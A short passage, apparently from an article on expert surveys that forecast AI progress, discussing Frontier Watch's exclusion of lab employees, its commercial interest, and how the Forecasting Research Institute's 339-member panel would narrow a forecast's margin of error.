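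Frontier Watch excludes employees of the laboratories it assesses. This removes respondents with a financial stake in the answer, but it also loses their knowledge of unreleased models, which would make a survey most useful. The company has its own interest because it sells a paid version of the analysis. Caruso discloses this and argues that selling the analysis rewards accuracy rather than any particular date.

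The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger, with 339 experts according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If all of them answered the question from the worked example, the margin on the year's extra gain would shrink from ±3.2*d* to about ±0.8*d*. The institute would only have to ask one additional question every quarter, in the same words each time, and record which models each respondent had used.
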